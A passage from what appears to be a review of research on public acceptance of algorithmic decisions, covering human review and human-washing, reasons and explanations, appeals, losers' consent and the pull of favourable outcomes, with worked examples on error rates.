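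Participants rated the hybrid higher on all three, although the result for integrity came from an analysis the researchers had not planned. Ability and integrity appeared to explain the effect on perceived fairness, so a reviewer seems to help to the extent that people think the reviewer is competent and principled. Participants gave more weight to whether a person was involved than to whether the algorithm applied fixed rules or estimated probabilities, or whether its data were public. Those details made no clear difference, although both host and city would have reason to care about them because they affect which homes the system flags.

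Adding a human supervisor doesn't always raise fairness ratings. Yurrita and colleagues point to two earlier studies, one of them by Yurrita, that found no significant difference between full automation and an algorithm supervised by a human. In one, the human checked every decision, and in the other, only those the algorithm made with low confidence.

Final approval by a human also doesn't supply everything that people want from a political decision. Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026), in *With AI through the energy crisis?*, asked 1,205 Germans about choosing sites for wind turbines. In one version a citizens' council proposed the sites, and in the other an AI did, using data that included local attitudes to wind power. In both versions, regional authority officials had to approve the sites. People rated the two processes as equally fair, appropriate and likely to achieve their goals, and the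 results as equally acceptable. The AI version scored lower only on input legitimacy, by 0.23 points on a five-point scale.

The EU budget experiment produced the same pattern when politicians approved the AI's proposal. The wind experiment is a harsher test, because the AI was compared with a council in which citizens deliberate. Lünich and colleagues expect a smaller gap if the alternative is ordinary planning by officials, who rarely convene such councils. Still, it makes sense that an official's approval would not restore citizens' influence, since an official can reject a bad site without giving residents a say.

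People's attitudes to wind power also predicted their acceptance of the decision far better than whether a council or an AI had proposed the sites. Trust in AI mattered more when an AI had proposed them, both for how people rated the process and for whether they accepted the result. Officials' approval did not cancel out people's doubts about AI.

### Which recommendations reviewers overturn

Whether a reviewer improves decisions depends on which recommendations the reviewer overturns. For decisions with two possible answers, such as stopping a payment or continuing it, let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, c the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer overturns, and f the share of right ones that the reviewer overturns. Then

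override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f

error rate after review = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × f

Review reduces errors only if e × c is greater than (1 − e) × f, where e is the algorithm's error rate, c is the share of its wrong recommendations that the reviewer overturns, and f is the share of its right ones that the reviewer overturns. If the algorithm is wrong in 10% of cases, the reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong recommendation as a right one. If it is wrong in 1% of cases, the reviewer must be more than 99 times as likely, so a more accurate algorithm is harder for a human to improve on by intervening.

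An agency can therefore learn little from the override rate alone. The table shows two hypothetical reviewers who each check 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong.

| | Reviewer who can spot errors | Reviewer who overrides at random |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overturned, out of 100 | 60 | 8 |
| Right recommendations overturned, out of 900 | 18 | 70 |
| Override rate | 7.8% | 7.8% |
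| Wrong decisions after review | 58 | 162 |

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's advice without checking it properly. A reviewer with extreme automation bias overturns nothing, so the 100 errors remain. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a computer's advice even when it is good, and it can increase the number of errors.

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a 2024 study for the European Commission, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested how professionals handle biased advice. They first asked 528 people in Italy and Germany to add up numbers against the clock and to decide how much of a loan to repay. They then used the results to train models to predict who would work or repay well. A "fair" version ignored gender and nationality, while a "generic" version used both and strongly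 favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

Next, 1,411 professionals in hiring and banking saw 12 pairs of these applicants and chose one from each pair. A third of the professionals worked alone, a third had the fair AI and a third had the generic one. Their pay depended on how well one of the applicants they chose had performed. Those with an AI knew which kind it was. Those with the generic AI read that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and they saw the marks the AI gave an applicant for being male or German.

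The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one, but they did not follow either very closely. When the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Most of them would have earned significantly more by following either AI every time, and those who had an AI earned no more than those who worked alone. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias.

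Even this weak influence was enough to pass on the bias. Professionals who worked alone favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, they no longer favoured women, but the nationality bias remained. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and against Italians. They had been warned, could see a list of marks and were completely free to disagree, and they often did. But their disagreements partly followed their own preferences among applicants, which shaped their choices as much with an AI as without one.

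In follow-up interviews, professionals said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. Because reviewers work for the employer, they may not protect applicants from a biased AI as applicants might expect. The generic AI in this experiment was also more accurate than the fair one, at about 91% compared with 85%, so an employer who cared only about performance would have wanted reviewers to follow it. The job in the experiment was adding sums for a few euros, and the effects could differ in hiring for a career, where applicants have interviews and references.

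Review can also go wrong when judges follow a tool's advice more often for some defendants than for others. *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reanalyses data from Virginia, whose sentencing commission gave judges a tool that assesses the risk of reoffending. Nearly every judge performed worse and less fairly with the tool than without it, as Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac had already found. The reanalysis attributes this to selective compliance. In an invented example, a tool recommends leniency for low-risk defendants of two racial groups at the same rate, but judges follow that advice 80% of the time for one group and 50% for the other. The sentences would be unequal even though the recommendations were even-handed. Checking the tool for bias would not reveal the problem, because it arises when judges choose which advice to take.

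The same work proposes a remedy, designing the recommendations around the judges' selective compliance. In calculations based on the Virginia data, this improved performance and fairness for almost every judge. In the European experiment, the fair AI removed one form of discrimination that the professionals had shown when working alone. So a human and an AI together can do better than the human alone. But in both cases the improvement came from changing the recommendations, and the reviewers were no better at telling good advice from bad.

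When people ignore much of an AI's advice, they can limit the damage from a bad system. The professionals ignored so much of the generic AI's advice that they probably discriminated less against women than the AI would have if it had chosen alone. But they ignored the fair AI just as much, which reduces the benefit of a good system.

### The human-washing argument

Human-washing is the use of nominal human review to make a flawed automated process look legitimate. Chen and colleagues warn about this because their participants hardly responded to how carefully the judge reviewed the case.

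1. People see an algorithm's decisions as fairer when a human reviews them.
2. A brief review achieves this about as well as a thorough one.
3. Thorough review costs more.
4. An agency that wants acceptance at the lowest cost therefore has reason to provide only a brief review.
5. A brief review leaves most of the algorithm's faults in place.
6. People therefore accept a flawed system that they would otherwise have resisted.

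The evidence for step 1 is good, despite the two null results that Yurrita and colleagues mention. Step 3 is hard to dispute. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach note that an official who analyses every case afresh saves no human labour, which was a large part of the reason for buying the algorithm. Step 4 can happen without bad faith. An agency could introduce careful review, then lose staff, and find that complaints do not rise as reviewers spend less time on each case.

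Step 2 is more open to challenge. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach found that people rate thorough review 0.36 points above occasional review, which gives an agency a reason to pay for it. But this depends on people knowing which kind of review they got, and in the experiments they knew because the researchers told them. The mother with the suspended child benefit would see at most a caseworker's name at the bottom of a letter, whether the review took ten seconds or an hour. An agency could also advertise thorough review and provide something less. So the argument may still hold in practice even if people care a great deal about the quality of review.

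How reviewers affect how closely acceptance tracks alignment depends on which systems get them. In the earlier example, all 100 systems carried an AI label that lowered acceptance. Suppose that giving a system a nominal reviewer, who changes no decisions, cancels this penalty.

| Systems with a nominal reviewer | Aligned accepted, out of 80 | Misaligned accepted, out of 20 | Tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
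| None | 58 | 2 | 0.625 |
| All | 70 | 5 | 0.625 |
| Only the misaligned | 58 | 5 | 0.475 |
| Only the aligned | 70 | 2 | 0.775 |

If every agency adds a reviewer, the reviewers only cancel the effect of the AI label, which someone who thinks the penalty for AI is mostly prejudice might welcome. Human-washing is damaging in the third row, where the agencies with something to hide are the ones that add reviewers. The last row would require reviewers to be a sign of a careful agency. That could happen while review is expensive and voluntary, but a free signature can't distinguish careful agencies for long, because careless ones can add it too.

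The argument's main weakness is that the evidence for steps 2 and 5 comes from different studies in different settings. The participants who found brief review acceptable were members of the public reading about judges, while the reviewers who failed to prevent discrimination were European professionals choosing between applicants in an online experiment. Nobody asked the rejected applicants whether the professional's involvement made the result seem fairer, or checked whether a judge giving a brief review would have caught a bad recommendation. Gaudeul and colleagues also did not compare brief with thorough review. Their professionals reviewed actively, so the result shows that active reviewers can pass on bias, which is a different failure from the one in step 5.

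The Virginia data come closer because they concern sentencing, which was also one of the decisions in the court experiments. People rate a judge who consults an algorithm as highly as a judge alone, but judges in Virginia did worse with the tool, so acceptance of hybrid decisions did not match their quality. However, the Virginia data compare judges with and without the tool, while human-washing is a claim about whether the judge improves on the algorithm. Testing that claim would require knowing how the tool's recommendations would have fared if the courts had applied them unchanged.

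A single experiment could measure both effects. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) ran half of it in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* They gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, told some that an AI had set the score and others that a person had, and used the experts' revised marks to measure how much unfairness remained. The other half would send those marks to students with the expert's signature and test whether students accept the corrected marks more often than the ones the expert left unchanged.

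## Reasons, transparency and the right to appeal

People who receive an official decision can sometimes see the reasons for it and ask for a review. HMRC could have told the mother whose child benefit it suspended that a computer had checked her travel records, given her a reason for the suspension, and offered her a way to challenge it. Notices, reasons and appeals are often all called transparency, but each can help or mislead people in a different way.

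A notice that a computer had stopped the payments would have warned the mother that bad data might be the cause. If thousands of families had received the same notice, a journalist or charity could have connected their cases. But a notice doesn't show how often the computer is wrong, and an agency can send one just to look open. A reason would have let her compare the facts HMRC relied on with what she knew, though a reason that sounds sensible can also satisfy someone who can't check it. An appeal would have let her use what she knew to get the decision changed, and the number of successful appeals is evidence about the whole system. But some people will accept a decision because they could appeal against it, even if hardly anybody appeals or wins.

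A reason can be an explanation or a justification. An explanation gives the causes of a decision, that is, what information the decision-maker used and how it led to the result. A justification gives the grounds that make the decision right, usually a rule and the facts that bring the case under it. If HMRC had written that its data showed the mother leaving the country and not coming back, it would have explained the suspension truthfully but not justified it, because the system was meant to find families who had emigrated and hers had not. An official who turns people down out of dislike can usually cite a valid rule, which justifies the decision without explaining it. To notice either problem, the person affected needs to know both what caused the decision and what is supposed to make it right.

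### Telling people that a computer decided

Martin and Waldman (2022), in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, asked about decisions by companies, using the same −100 to +100 slider as in their survey on government programs. Across nine surveys, a total of 4,227 people in the United States rated short descriptions of a program that chose adverts, suggested songs, took down videos, hired staff or decided insurance claims. Some descriptions included a safeguard: the company notified people that a program had made the decision, assessed the system's impact, paid an outside firm to audit it for bias every year, hired a professional to oversee it, or let people appeal to a review board.

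Most of these safeguards did no better than a bare notice. In the survey where respondents knew only the type of decision and the safeguard, an impact assessment lowered the rating by 6.6 points compared with a notice, an overseer by 6.5 and an audit by 3.0. Only an appeal raised it, by 4.5 points. In another survey, where respondents also knew whether the decision had gone well for the person, an appeal raised the rating by 8.3 points and an audit by 3.0. An impact assessment still lowered it by 4.6, and an overseer made no clear difference. The overseer result is odd, because nearly the same sentence added 11 points in the survey on government. People may expect less from a professional paid by a company to oversee its own program.

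Respondents reacted far more strongly to what the decision was based on. In some versions, they read that the program had partly used the person's race and ethnicity. This lowered the average rating from −4 to −44 for decisions against the person and from 33 to −34 for decisions in the person's favour, so respondents objected to the use of race even when the program gave the person the job. Using the day of the week, which is arbitrary but not discriminatory, also lowered ratings a great deal.

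So disclosure can help acceptance track alignment if people learn what went into a decision, not just that a computer was involved. But the researchers told respondents about the use of race, and a company that uses race has good reason not to disclose it. The company may not even know it is using race, because a program can infer race from other data that correlate with it.

### What a reason adds to a refusal

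In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) tested how much the reason an authority gives matters. They showed 4,250 people in Germany three official decisions, on an Afghan asylum seeker's request to move from Cologne to Hamburg to be near his sister, a mother's application for a place in a bilingual daycare centre within walking distance, and a business psychology graduate's application for a master's degree in psychology. Half of the participants saw decision letters signed by an official, and the other half saw unsigned letters that opened by stating that the decision was fully automated.

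Each participant saw one of five types of letter. One type gave only the decision. The table shows what the other four added in the daycare case. It also shows how much each raised fairness ratings, on a seven-point scale, across all three cases compared with a letter that gave no reason.

| Type of reason | Content in the daycare case | Gain, human decision | Gain, automated decision |
|---|---|---|---|
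| Placebo | The authority followed the applicable regulations | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Abstract rule | Places depend on capacity, distance from home and starting date | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Causal | The rule, and the chosen centres have no free place | 0.82 | 1.22 |
| Counterfactual | The rule, and the mother could have had an offer if she had considered centres further away | 0.74 | 1.10 |

When a decision came with no reason, a placebo reason or an abstract rule, people rated the automated decision at least 0.47 points below the human one. The gap fell to 0.17 with a causal reason and to 0.21 with a counterfactual one. The remaining gap could be due to chance in the asylum and university cases, but it was still clear in the daycare case.

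In the robot court experiments, human judges gained at least as much as the algorithm from a hearing or a clearer decision. Here, automated decisions gained more from a reason than signed ones did. A signature may already suggest that someone looked at the case, so that a reason about the particular family adds less. An automated letter with a causal reason scored about 0.6 points higher than a signed letter with no reason. Authorities do send signed letters without reasons, and Henning and Langenbach point out that some legal systems exempt automated decisions from the duty to give reasons.

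*Perceptions of Fairness and Trustworthiness Based on Explanations* (Schoeffer, Machowski and Kuehl, 2022) reports an experiment in which the gap was reversed. Participants were told that either a lender's automated system or a company representative had refused someone a loan. Everyone received the same thorough explanation: the applicant's details, a ranking of eleven factors by importance, and three changes that would each have led to approval. In 196 responses, the system scored 3.68 out of 5 for informational fairness, meaning how adequately the decision was explained to the applicant, and the human scored 3.47. Trustworthiness did not differ significantly. The participants were young, averaging 26, and the preference for the system came from those who knew more about AI. A numerical-looking ranking of factors may also seem more natural from a computer than from a loan officer. Still,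 the result fits the German one in that people who get a full account of a decision care less that a machine made it.

How much of this depends on the reasons being true? The placebo gives a partial answer. Nearly any authority can write that it followed the applicable regulations, and the sentence gives the mother no information about her case. Yet it produced almost half of the gain from a causal reason when a human had decided, and about a quarter when the decision was automated. In the university case, a placebo from a human did as well as an individual reason. (The rule in that case was long, and Henning and Langenbach suspect that it put readers off.)

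Participants saw only the letter, so the individual reasons would have raised its ratings by the same amount even if they had been false. If the daycare centres had actually had ten free places, participants would have read the same letter and given it the same ratings.

Outside the experiment, though, the mother could ring the daycare centres to check the claim "No free place at the three centres you chose", and she would have grounds to complain if it was wrong. This is the real advantage of an individual reason over a placebo, and ratings of letters can't capture it. If enough people check, acceptance will depend on whether authorities get their facts right. But this only works for facts the recipient can check. An applicant told that credit history mattered more than income has no way to find out whether it did.

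Henning and Langenbach also used cases in which clear criteria led directly to the result. With a complex model, a causal explanation may not be possible, and the same refusal may have many counterfactuals, some about things the applicant can't change. An accurate counterfactual may show that the applicant would have succeeded if not for something the law forbids the authority to consider. Authorities would be least willing to send that explanation, although it would be the most useful one to the applicant, because it would show that the refusal was unjustified.

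### Whether explanations help people find errors

Officials who work with an AI also receive explanations, and many researchers have hoped that these would help them catch unfair recommendations. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) tested this in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, using a task from online recruitment. They asked 600 people to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each person was a professor or a teacher, with a small bonus for each right answer. An AI recommended an answer for each biography. It got six of the 14 wrong, always in line with a gender stereotype, labelling three women professors as teachers and three men teachers as professors.

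A third of the participants saw only the recommendations. The others also saw highlighted words that had counted towards each one. To produce these highlights, the researchers had trained one model on words related to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and another on words that predict gender, including "husband" and "wife" but also "dance" and "engineering". They chose biographies on which both models gave the same answer, so the participants received identical recommendations with different explanations.

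Participants who saw job-related words rated the AI's fairness at 3.53 out of 5, and those who saw gendered words rated it at 2.54. Participants who thought the AI least fair overrode 52% of its recommendations, compared with 31% among those who thought it fairest. But those who thought it least fair overrode right and wrong recommendations in the same proportion as everyone else. Accuracy was 59% without explanations, 57% with job-related words and 58% with gendered words, and these differences could be due to chance. Always following the AI would have given 57% accuracy.

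Explanations did change who the errors affected. Without them, participants mistook professors for teachers 19 percentage points more often when the professor was a woman. Explanations that showed gendered words cut this gap to about 10 points, because participants who distrusted the AI classified more women as professors and more men as teachers, whether or not that was correct. Explanations that showed job-related words made the AI look fairer but widened the gap.

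Participants had a defensible reason to distrust the model that relied on "husband" and "wife". Those words are a poor basis for judging occupations, even if the model happened to agree with the better-looking one on these 14 people. But the model that relied on job-related words was not fair either, because it made exactly the same stereotyped errors. A model can use no openly gendered words and still treat men and women differently. Participants could have discovered this only by comparing the model's errors, not by reading its highlights.

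All of these explanations were accurate, since each showed words the model really used. Schoeffer and colleagues review other studies, in which the explanations were empty or misleading. Eiband and colleagues found in 2019 that explanations with no information about an AI could produce about as much trust as real ones. Banovic and colleagues showed in 2023 that people rely on an AI more when explanations exaggerate what it can do. Several teams have also shown that a developer can manipulate explanations to hide a model's use of sensitive information, a practice some call "fairwashing". Together with the placebo letters, these studies are fairly strong evidence that much of the gain from explanations does not depend on their being true, at least until somebody checks them.

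### What an appeal adds

In Martin and Waldman's surveys, the option to appeal raised ratings most when the decision went against the person. The average rating for these decisions was −4.1 when respondents read about no safeguard and 17.9 when they read that the person could appeal. For decisions in the person's favour, it rose only from 33.2 to 35.8. The figures with and without an appeal come from separate surveys, so part of the 22-point rise may reflect differences between the respondents. A program that used race and decided against someone was still rated poorly when the person could appeal, at −33 compared with −44 without that option.

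Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, compared explanations, human oversight and appeals in one experiment. Their 267 participants read that a bank had refused someone called Kim a loan for a house or a holiday. Some versions explained how much each factor had counted and what would have led to approval. In some, a bank employee stepped in whenever the algorithm was unsure. Depending on the version, Kim had no way to challenge the refusal, could send objections and new information to the same system, or could ask a different human to decide afresh from the information already on file.

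Explanations improved ratings of the information Kim received, while appeals improved ratings of the procedure. There was moderate evidence that human oversight had no effect on ratings of the procedure. Ratings of the procedure predicted overall fairness much better than ratings of the information did. In an exploratory analysis, explanations made the biggest difference to people who knew little about AI, who are probably also the least able to tell a good explanation from a bad one.

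Participants thought an appeal made errors easier to correct, but they still rated Kim's chance to express a view below zero on a scale from −3 to 3. The rating was −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 with an appeal to the same system and −0.65 with an appeal to a new person. Ratings of Kim's influence over the outcome also stayed negative. Yurrita and colleagues mention an earlier study by Vaccaro and colleagues in which none of the appeal designs improved perceived fairness, so an appeal does not always make a decision seem fairer.

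Participants found the two kinds of appeal about equally fair, although they would catch different mistakes. HMRC's travel data were incomplete. If the mother could have sent in proof of her return, even the same automated system might have restored her payments. A new caseworker who looked only at the data on file would have seen the same gap and might have stopped them again. If the data had been correct but the rule flawed, the new caseworker would have been the better choice. An appeal that allows both new evidence and a new judgment covers both cases, but someone told only that an appeal exists can't tell which kind it is.

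Appeals can find errors that ordinary review misses because the people affected help to select the cases. As before, let e be the share of decisions that are wrong. People appeal against a share a of the wrong decisions and a share b of the right ones. The appeals panel overturns a share c of the wrong decisions it hears and a share f of the right ones. Then

error rate after appeals = e × (1 − a × c) + (1 − e) × b × f

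Suppose HMRC suspends payments to 1,000 families, 100 of them wrongly. The table compares three hypothetical appeal systems. In the first two, the panel overturns 80% of the wrong suspensions it reviews and 10% of the correct ones.

| | Families know the reason | Families don't know the reason | Panel rejects every appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals from the 100 wrongly suspended | 50 | 20 | 50 |
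| Appeals from the 900 rightly suspended | 90 | 180 | 90 |
| Wrong suspensions corrected | 40 | 16 | 0 |
| Right suspensions overturned | 9 | 18 | 0 |
| Wrong decisions after appeals | 69 | 102 | 100 |

When families know that HMRC stopped their payments because it thinks they have emigrated, those who never left are more likely to appeal. About 36% of the suspensions that reach the panel are then wrong, compared with 10% of all suspensions. To reduce errors, the panel only has to be more than 1.8 times as likely to overturn a wrong suspension as a right one. A caseworker who reviews every suspension would have to be more than nine times as likely. Without a reason, families in the example appeal at the same rate whether or not HMRC is right, so only 10% of the suspensions that reach the panel are wrong, and the same panel leaves slightly more errors than there were before the appeals.

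Participants in the loan experiment saw no such connection. They rated the procedure as fairer when Kim could appeal, but adding an explanation did not make the appeal raise their ratings any further. An agency could therefore offer appeals without reasons and improve its fairness ratings just as much, while correcting far fewer mistakes.

Even when decisions come with good reasons, appeals only find errors that hurt the person who could appeal. A family that has emigrated and still receives child benefit won't complain. Some people who have been wronged won't either, especially if they are short of time or afraid of officials. The number of successful appeals is therefore a poor estimate of the number of errors, though a sudden rise would be good reason to examine the system.

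Neither Martin and Waldman nor Yurrita and colleagues told participants how often appeals succeed, so their studies don't show whether a right to appeal would still raise acceptance if no appeal ever succeeded. A respondent who reads only that the person can appeal to a review board would give the same rating to all three systems in the table, including the one that rejects everybody. For such respondents the gain in acceptance would remain, much as it would with nominal human review. It might not last among people who appeal and lose, or who hear from neighbours that nobody wins. To find out, researchers could repeat Martin and Waldman's survey with the share of successful appeals added to each description, or follow real claimants before and after their appeals.

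### Losers' consent

Appeals are for people who think a decision about them was wrong, but someone who loses a vote may dislike the result even if the count was correct. Political scientists use the term "losers' consent" for the losing side's willingness to accept the outcome as legitimate. Fulay and colleagues built their AI interviewer and interactive display to strengthen this consent.

The 181 participants voted on three proposals: a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring to combat inequality, and strong priority for domestic over foreign applicants. However they voted, they then learned that the decision had gone the other way. About half had first used the display, which included recordings of other participants talking about their lives.

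The display raised trust in the decisions by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of how they were made by 0.77. Willingness to abide by them rose by only 0.34, an increase that could be due to chance. People's views on the proposals did not change measurably, so trust did not rise simply because people came to agree with the result. It is easier to say that one trusts a vote than to promise to abide by it, and willingness to abide is the closer measure of acceptance in the sense of going along with a decision.

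About half of the participants had also done the 45-minute AI interview. They felt more heard, but the interview did not clearly raise their trust, and the display raised it by only about 0.18 standard deviations. Fulay and colleagues suggest that people who had put more into the process took the defeat harder. If that is right, an agency that consults people at length and then decides against them may gain less trust from being open than it expects.

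The experiment also comes closer than the others to testing whether trust survives a false account of a decision. To make everyone lose, the researchers selected profiles whose average opinion matched a result fixed in advance. Supporters of the $30 minimum wage saw a group whose predicted support averaged 41 out of 100, while opponents saw one that averaged 63. The display raised trust even though the researchers had created the majority by choosing which real people and recordings to show. No version gave an honest picture of opinion, so the experiment doesn't show whether an accurate one would have raised trust more.

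In follow-up interviews, some participants suspected that the vote percentages "were not real". One was reassured by "hearing myself" among the recordings and correctly concluded that the profiles were genuine, but this was no evidence about the percentages. Another objected that majority support was "not a reason" and wanted to know whether the policy would be good for business. The vote explained why the proposal had passed, but this participant wanted a justification for it. Others compared the process with city elections, which have identifiable officials, reporters who look into what happened, and public counts, which would have exposed the invented majority in this case.

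## Favourable outcomes, accuracy and visible errors

The mother whose child benefit stopped after a holiday could also judge HMRC's system by its result. A result seems a better guide to alignment than a signature or a letter, because the system is meant to produce good results.

But a "good" result can be favourable, meaning the person gets what they wanted; correct, meaning it fits the rules and the facts; or the product of a system that is accurate and fair across everyone it decides about. The mother's suspension was unfavourable and incorrect. For a family that had emigrated, losing its payments was unfavourable but correct, and keeping them was favourable but incorrect. None of these families could tell from its own case how often the system made mistakes.

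### How a person's own result affects their ratings

Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, compared the effects of a favourable result and of bias against groups. They told 579 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers that an algorithm would decide whether to give them the site's "Masters" qualification, which opens up better-paid tasks. Each worker first saw a table of the algorithm's error rates. One version showed rates of about 6% for every group. The other showed 2.6% for men and 10.7% for women, with rates by race ranging from 0.7% for white workers to 14.1% for workers in the "other" category. Participants had to pass a quiz on the description before learning whether they had received the qualification. The researchers had actually assigned these results at random.

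Failing lowered fairness ratings by 1.03 points on a seven-point scale, while the biased error rates lowered them by 0.40. Four other factors together explained less than 1% of the variation in ratings: who had built the algorithm, how it worked, whether the organisation published details of it, and whether staff considered each case afterwards.

The workers who failed may have had reason to rate the algorithm lower, since someone who is sure of their work can take failing as a sign that the algorithm makes mistakes. But the researchers had asked everyone beforehand which result they expected, and those who expected to fail also gave lower ratings when they did. This suggests that people disliked the bad result itself, although people can expect to fail without thinking they deserve to. One woman over 54, for example, expected to fail because the table showed more errors for people like her.

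Self-interest can outweigh even open unfairness when people judge how fair a decision-maker is. Miazek and Bocian (2025), in *When AI is fairer than humans*, ran three American experiments on financial decisions, with 1,880 participants in total. In the last experiment, people rated decision-makers whose unfair decisions benefited them as fairer than those whose fair decisions left them worse off.

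Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *AI Resource Allocation*, asked 929 people in Germany to imagine that an AI was allocating tasks at work, working hours, garden plots and kindergarten places. Participants stated their preferences, then got what they wanted in two of the four cases, picked at random. A favourable result raised ratings of the outcome's fairness by 1.44 points on a five-point scale, acceptance by 0.69 and trust by 0.65. It also raised ratings of the procedure's fairness by 0.83, although the procedure was the same. The allocations were hypothetical, so the effects could differ when people have something to lose.

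Explaining the AI made no difference to any of these ratings, even after a bad result. Participants saw no explanation, a brief description of the factors the AI had weighed, or a technical account with a diagram of a neural network. In the German decision letters, by contrast, giving reasons raised fairness ratings a good deal. The two findings may not conflict, because the letters that helped most explained why that particular person had received a bad result, whereas the explanations here covered only how the AI worked in general.

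Judging a system by one's own result makes some sense for garden plots, because the purpose of the allocation is to give people plots they want. A system that gives more people their first choice is better aligned with them, and adding up everyone's satisfaction is a reasonable way to measure this. The same reasoning doesn't apply to benefits, because people who are not entitled to the money want it too.

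*AI-Based Decision Making* (Esch, Fares and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, reports a field experiment on real allocations. The participants were 329 students in 39 courses at a German university who needed topics for presentations and projects. In some courses the lecturer announced that an AI would allocate the topics. In others the lecturer claimed to do it personally and took a two- or three-minute break to make this believable. The same matching algorithm allocated the topics in every course. Some lecturers also told their students that the process was fair.

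The statistical analysis gave moderate evidence that neither the supposed decision-maker nor the assurance of fairness affected students' ratings of fairness, trust, satisfaction or outrage. All four ratings were strongly related to how favourable students found their topic. However, students rated favourability themselves, after the allocation, so a student in a good mood may simply have rated everything more positively. The experiments that assigned results at random are better evidence that favourable results cause higher ratings.

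### Bad news from an AI

Choi and Chao (2024), in *For Me or Against Me?*, tested whether people accept an unfavourable decision more readily from an AI or from a person. In six experiments with a total of 2,794 participants, people imagined a dispute at work, such as one with a colleague who had taken credit for their work, in which either a human manager or an AI decided for or against them. Participants who lost considered the AI fairer than the manager and were more willing to accept its decision, apparently because they thought of it as unemotional, while those who won considered the two about equally fair. Reminding participants that AI can reproduce human biases reduced the AI's advantage.

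In the robot court experiments, John Smith lost every time and people still rated the human judge as fairer. This may be because those participants were watching someone else lose, while Choi and Chao's were imagining their own loss at the hands of a manager who might have favourites. Few people would suspect a judge of that kind of favouritism. Across eleven studies in *Thumbs Up or Down*, Yalcin, Lim and colleagues (2022) found that consumers reacted less positively to a favourable decision when an algorithm, rather than a person, had made it. The difference was smaller for unfavourable decisions.

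Choi and Chao's findings differ from those of Yalcin and colleagues on whether people responded more favourably to the AI or the human, but in both, people's reactions depended less on their own outcome when an AI had decided. Miazek and Bocian found this too, and attribute it partly to people seeing less of a mind in an AI and liking it less. The course allocations showed no such difference, though Esch, Fares and colleagues suggest that the decision-maker might matter when outcomes are very unfavourable.

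Nothing in these experiments suggests that people who care less about their own result pay more attention to the quality of the system. Choi and Chao's participants preferred to lose to an AI, though they had no evidence that it decided disputes well. In a later article for managers, Chao and Choi (2026) warn that employees are more likely to resign themselves to unfair AI decisions than to rebel against them. They advise firms to audit their systems and track complaints and appeals. That is sensible, but if people appeal less against an AI, complaints could fall after an AI replaces a manager even if its decisions are worse.

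### Choosing a system before there is a result

People seem to care much more about accuracy when they choose between systems in advance. Horvath, James and colleagues ran a conjoint experiment in December 2019, reported in *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (2023). An online panel of 2,143 people in the UK chose between systems for processing work visas or parking permits. Each system combined an algorithm with an official in some proportion. The parking permits came in two versions, one where officials had little discretion and one where they had a lot.

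The table shows how much each change raised or lowered the chance that people chose a system, in percentage points.

| Change | Visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm is right 99% of the time, not 80% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| Highest cost per application, not £10 | −20 | −18 | −18 |
| No appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| No information about how the algorithm works | −3 | −5 | −3 |
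| Official makes 75% of the decision, not 0% | +4 | +3 | +1 |

Accuracy and cost had the largest effects, and human involvement had one of the smallest. For parking permits, both effects of human involvement could be due to chance. The sizes of these effects depend on the ranges the researchers chose. The highest cost was £1,000 for visas and £100 for parking permits, and a smaller range would have made cost look less important. A fairer comparison is that, for visas, having an official make three-quarters of the decision was worth about half as much as raising the algorithm's accuracy from 80% to 90%.

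This matches the American job seekers' choices. In both studies the researchers supplied the error rates, and people had no result of their own to react to. Horvath and colleagues told participants only how often the algorithm was right, not whether it erred by refusing people who qualified or by admitting people who did not.

People may also want accuracy without considering it part of fairness. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (2026), fairness ratings hardly changed when a system's accuracy rose or fell by the same amount for two racial groups. But a ten-point gap in accuracy between the groups changed people's judgments about the fairest way to treat them. So a system that makes many mistakes about everyone could still seem fair.

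### Two systems and 100,000 claims

Suppose 100,000 people claim a benefit from an agency, and 80,000 of them are eligible. The agency could use either of two systems to decide the claims. System X refuses 3,000 eligible people and pays 10,000 ineligible ones. System Y refuses 1,000 eligible people and pays 2,000 ineligible ones.

| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible claimants paid | 77,000 | 79,000 |
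| Eligible claimants refused | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Ineligible claimants paid | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Ineligible claimants refused | 10,000 | 18,000 |
| Total errors | 13,000 | 3,000 |
| Total refusals | 13,000 (13%) | 19,000 (19%) |

Y serves eligible claimants and the public better than X does, and only ineligible claimants do better under X. But if everyone who gets the money is satisfied and everyone who doesn't is dissatisfied, satisfaction is 87% with X and 81% with Y. If acceptance follows satisfaction, and Y counts as aligned with the public and X as misaligned, tracking is 0.81 − 0.87, or −0.06, which means acceptance would be higher for the worse system.

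This happens because the two kinds of error affect satisfaction in opposite ways:

people paid = eligible claimants − wrongful refusals + wrongful payments

total errors = wrongful refusals + wrongful payments

Wrongful refusals and wrongful payments are both errors, but refusals make claimants unhappy and payments make them happy. Satisfaction therefore ranks two systems correctly if they differ only in wrongful refusals, but can rank them incorrectly if one pays more people who don't qualify.

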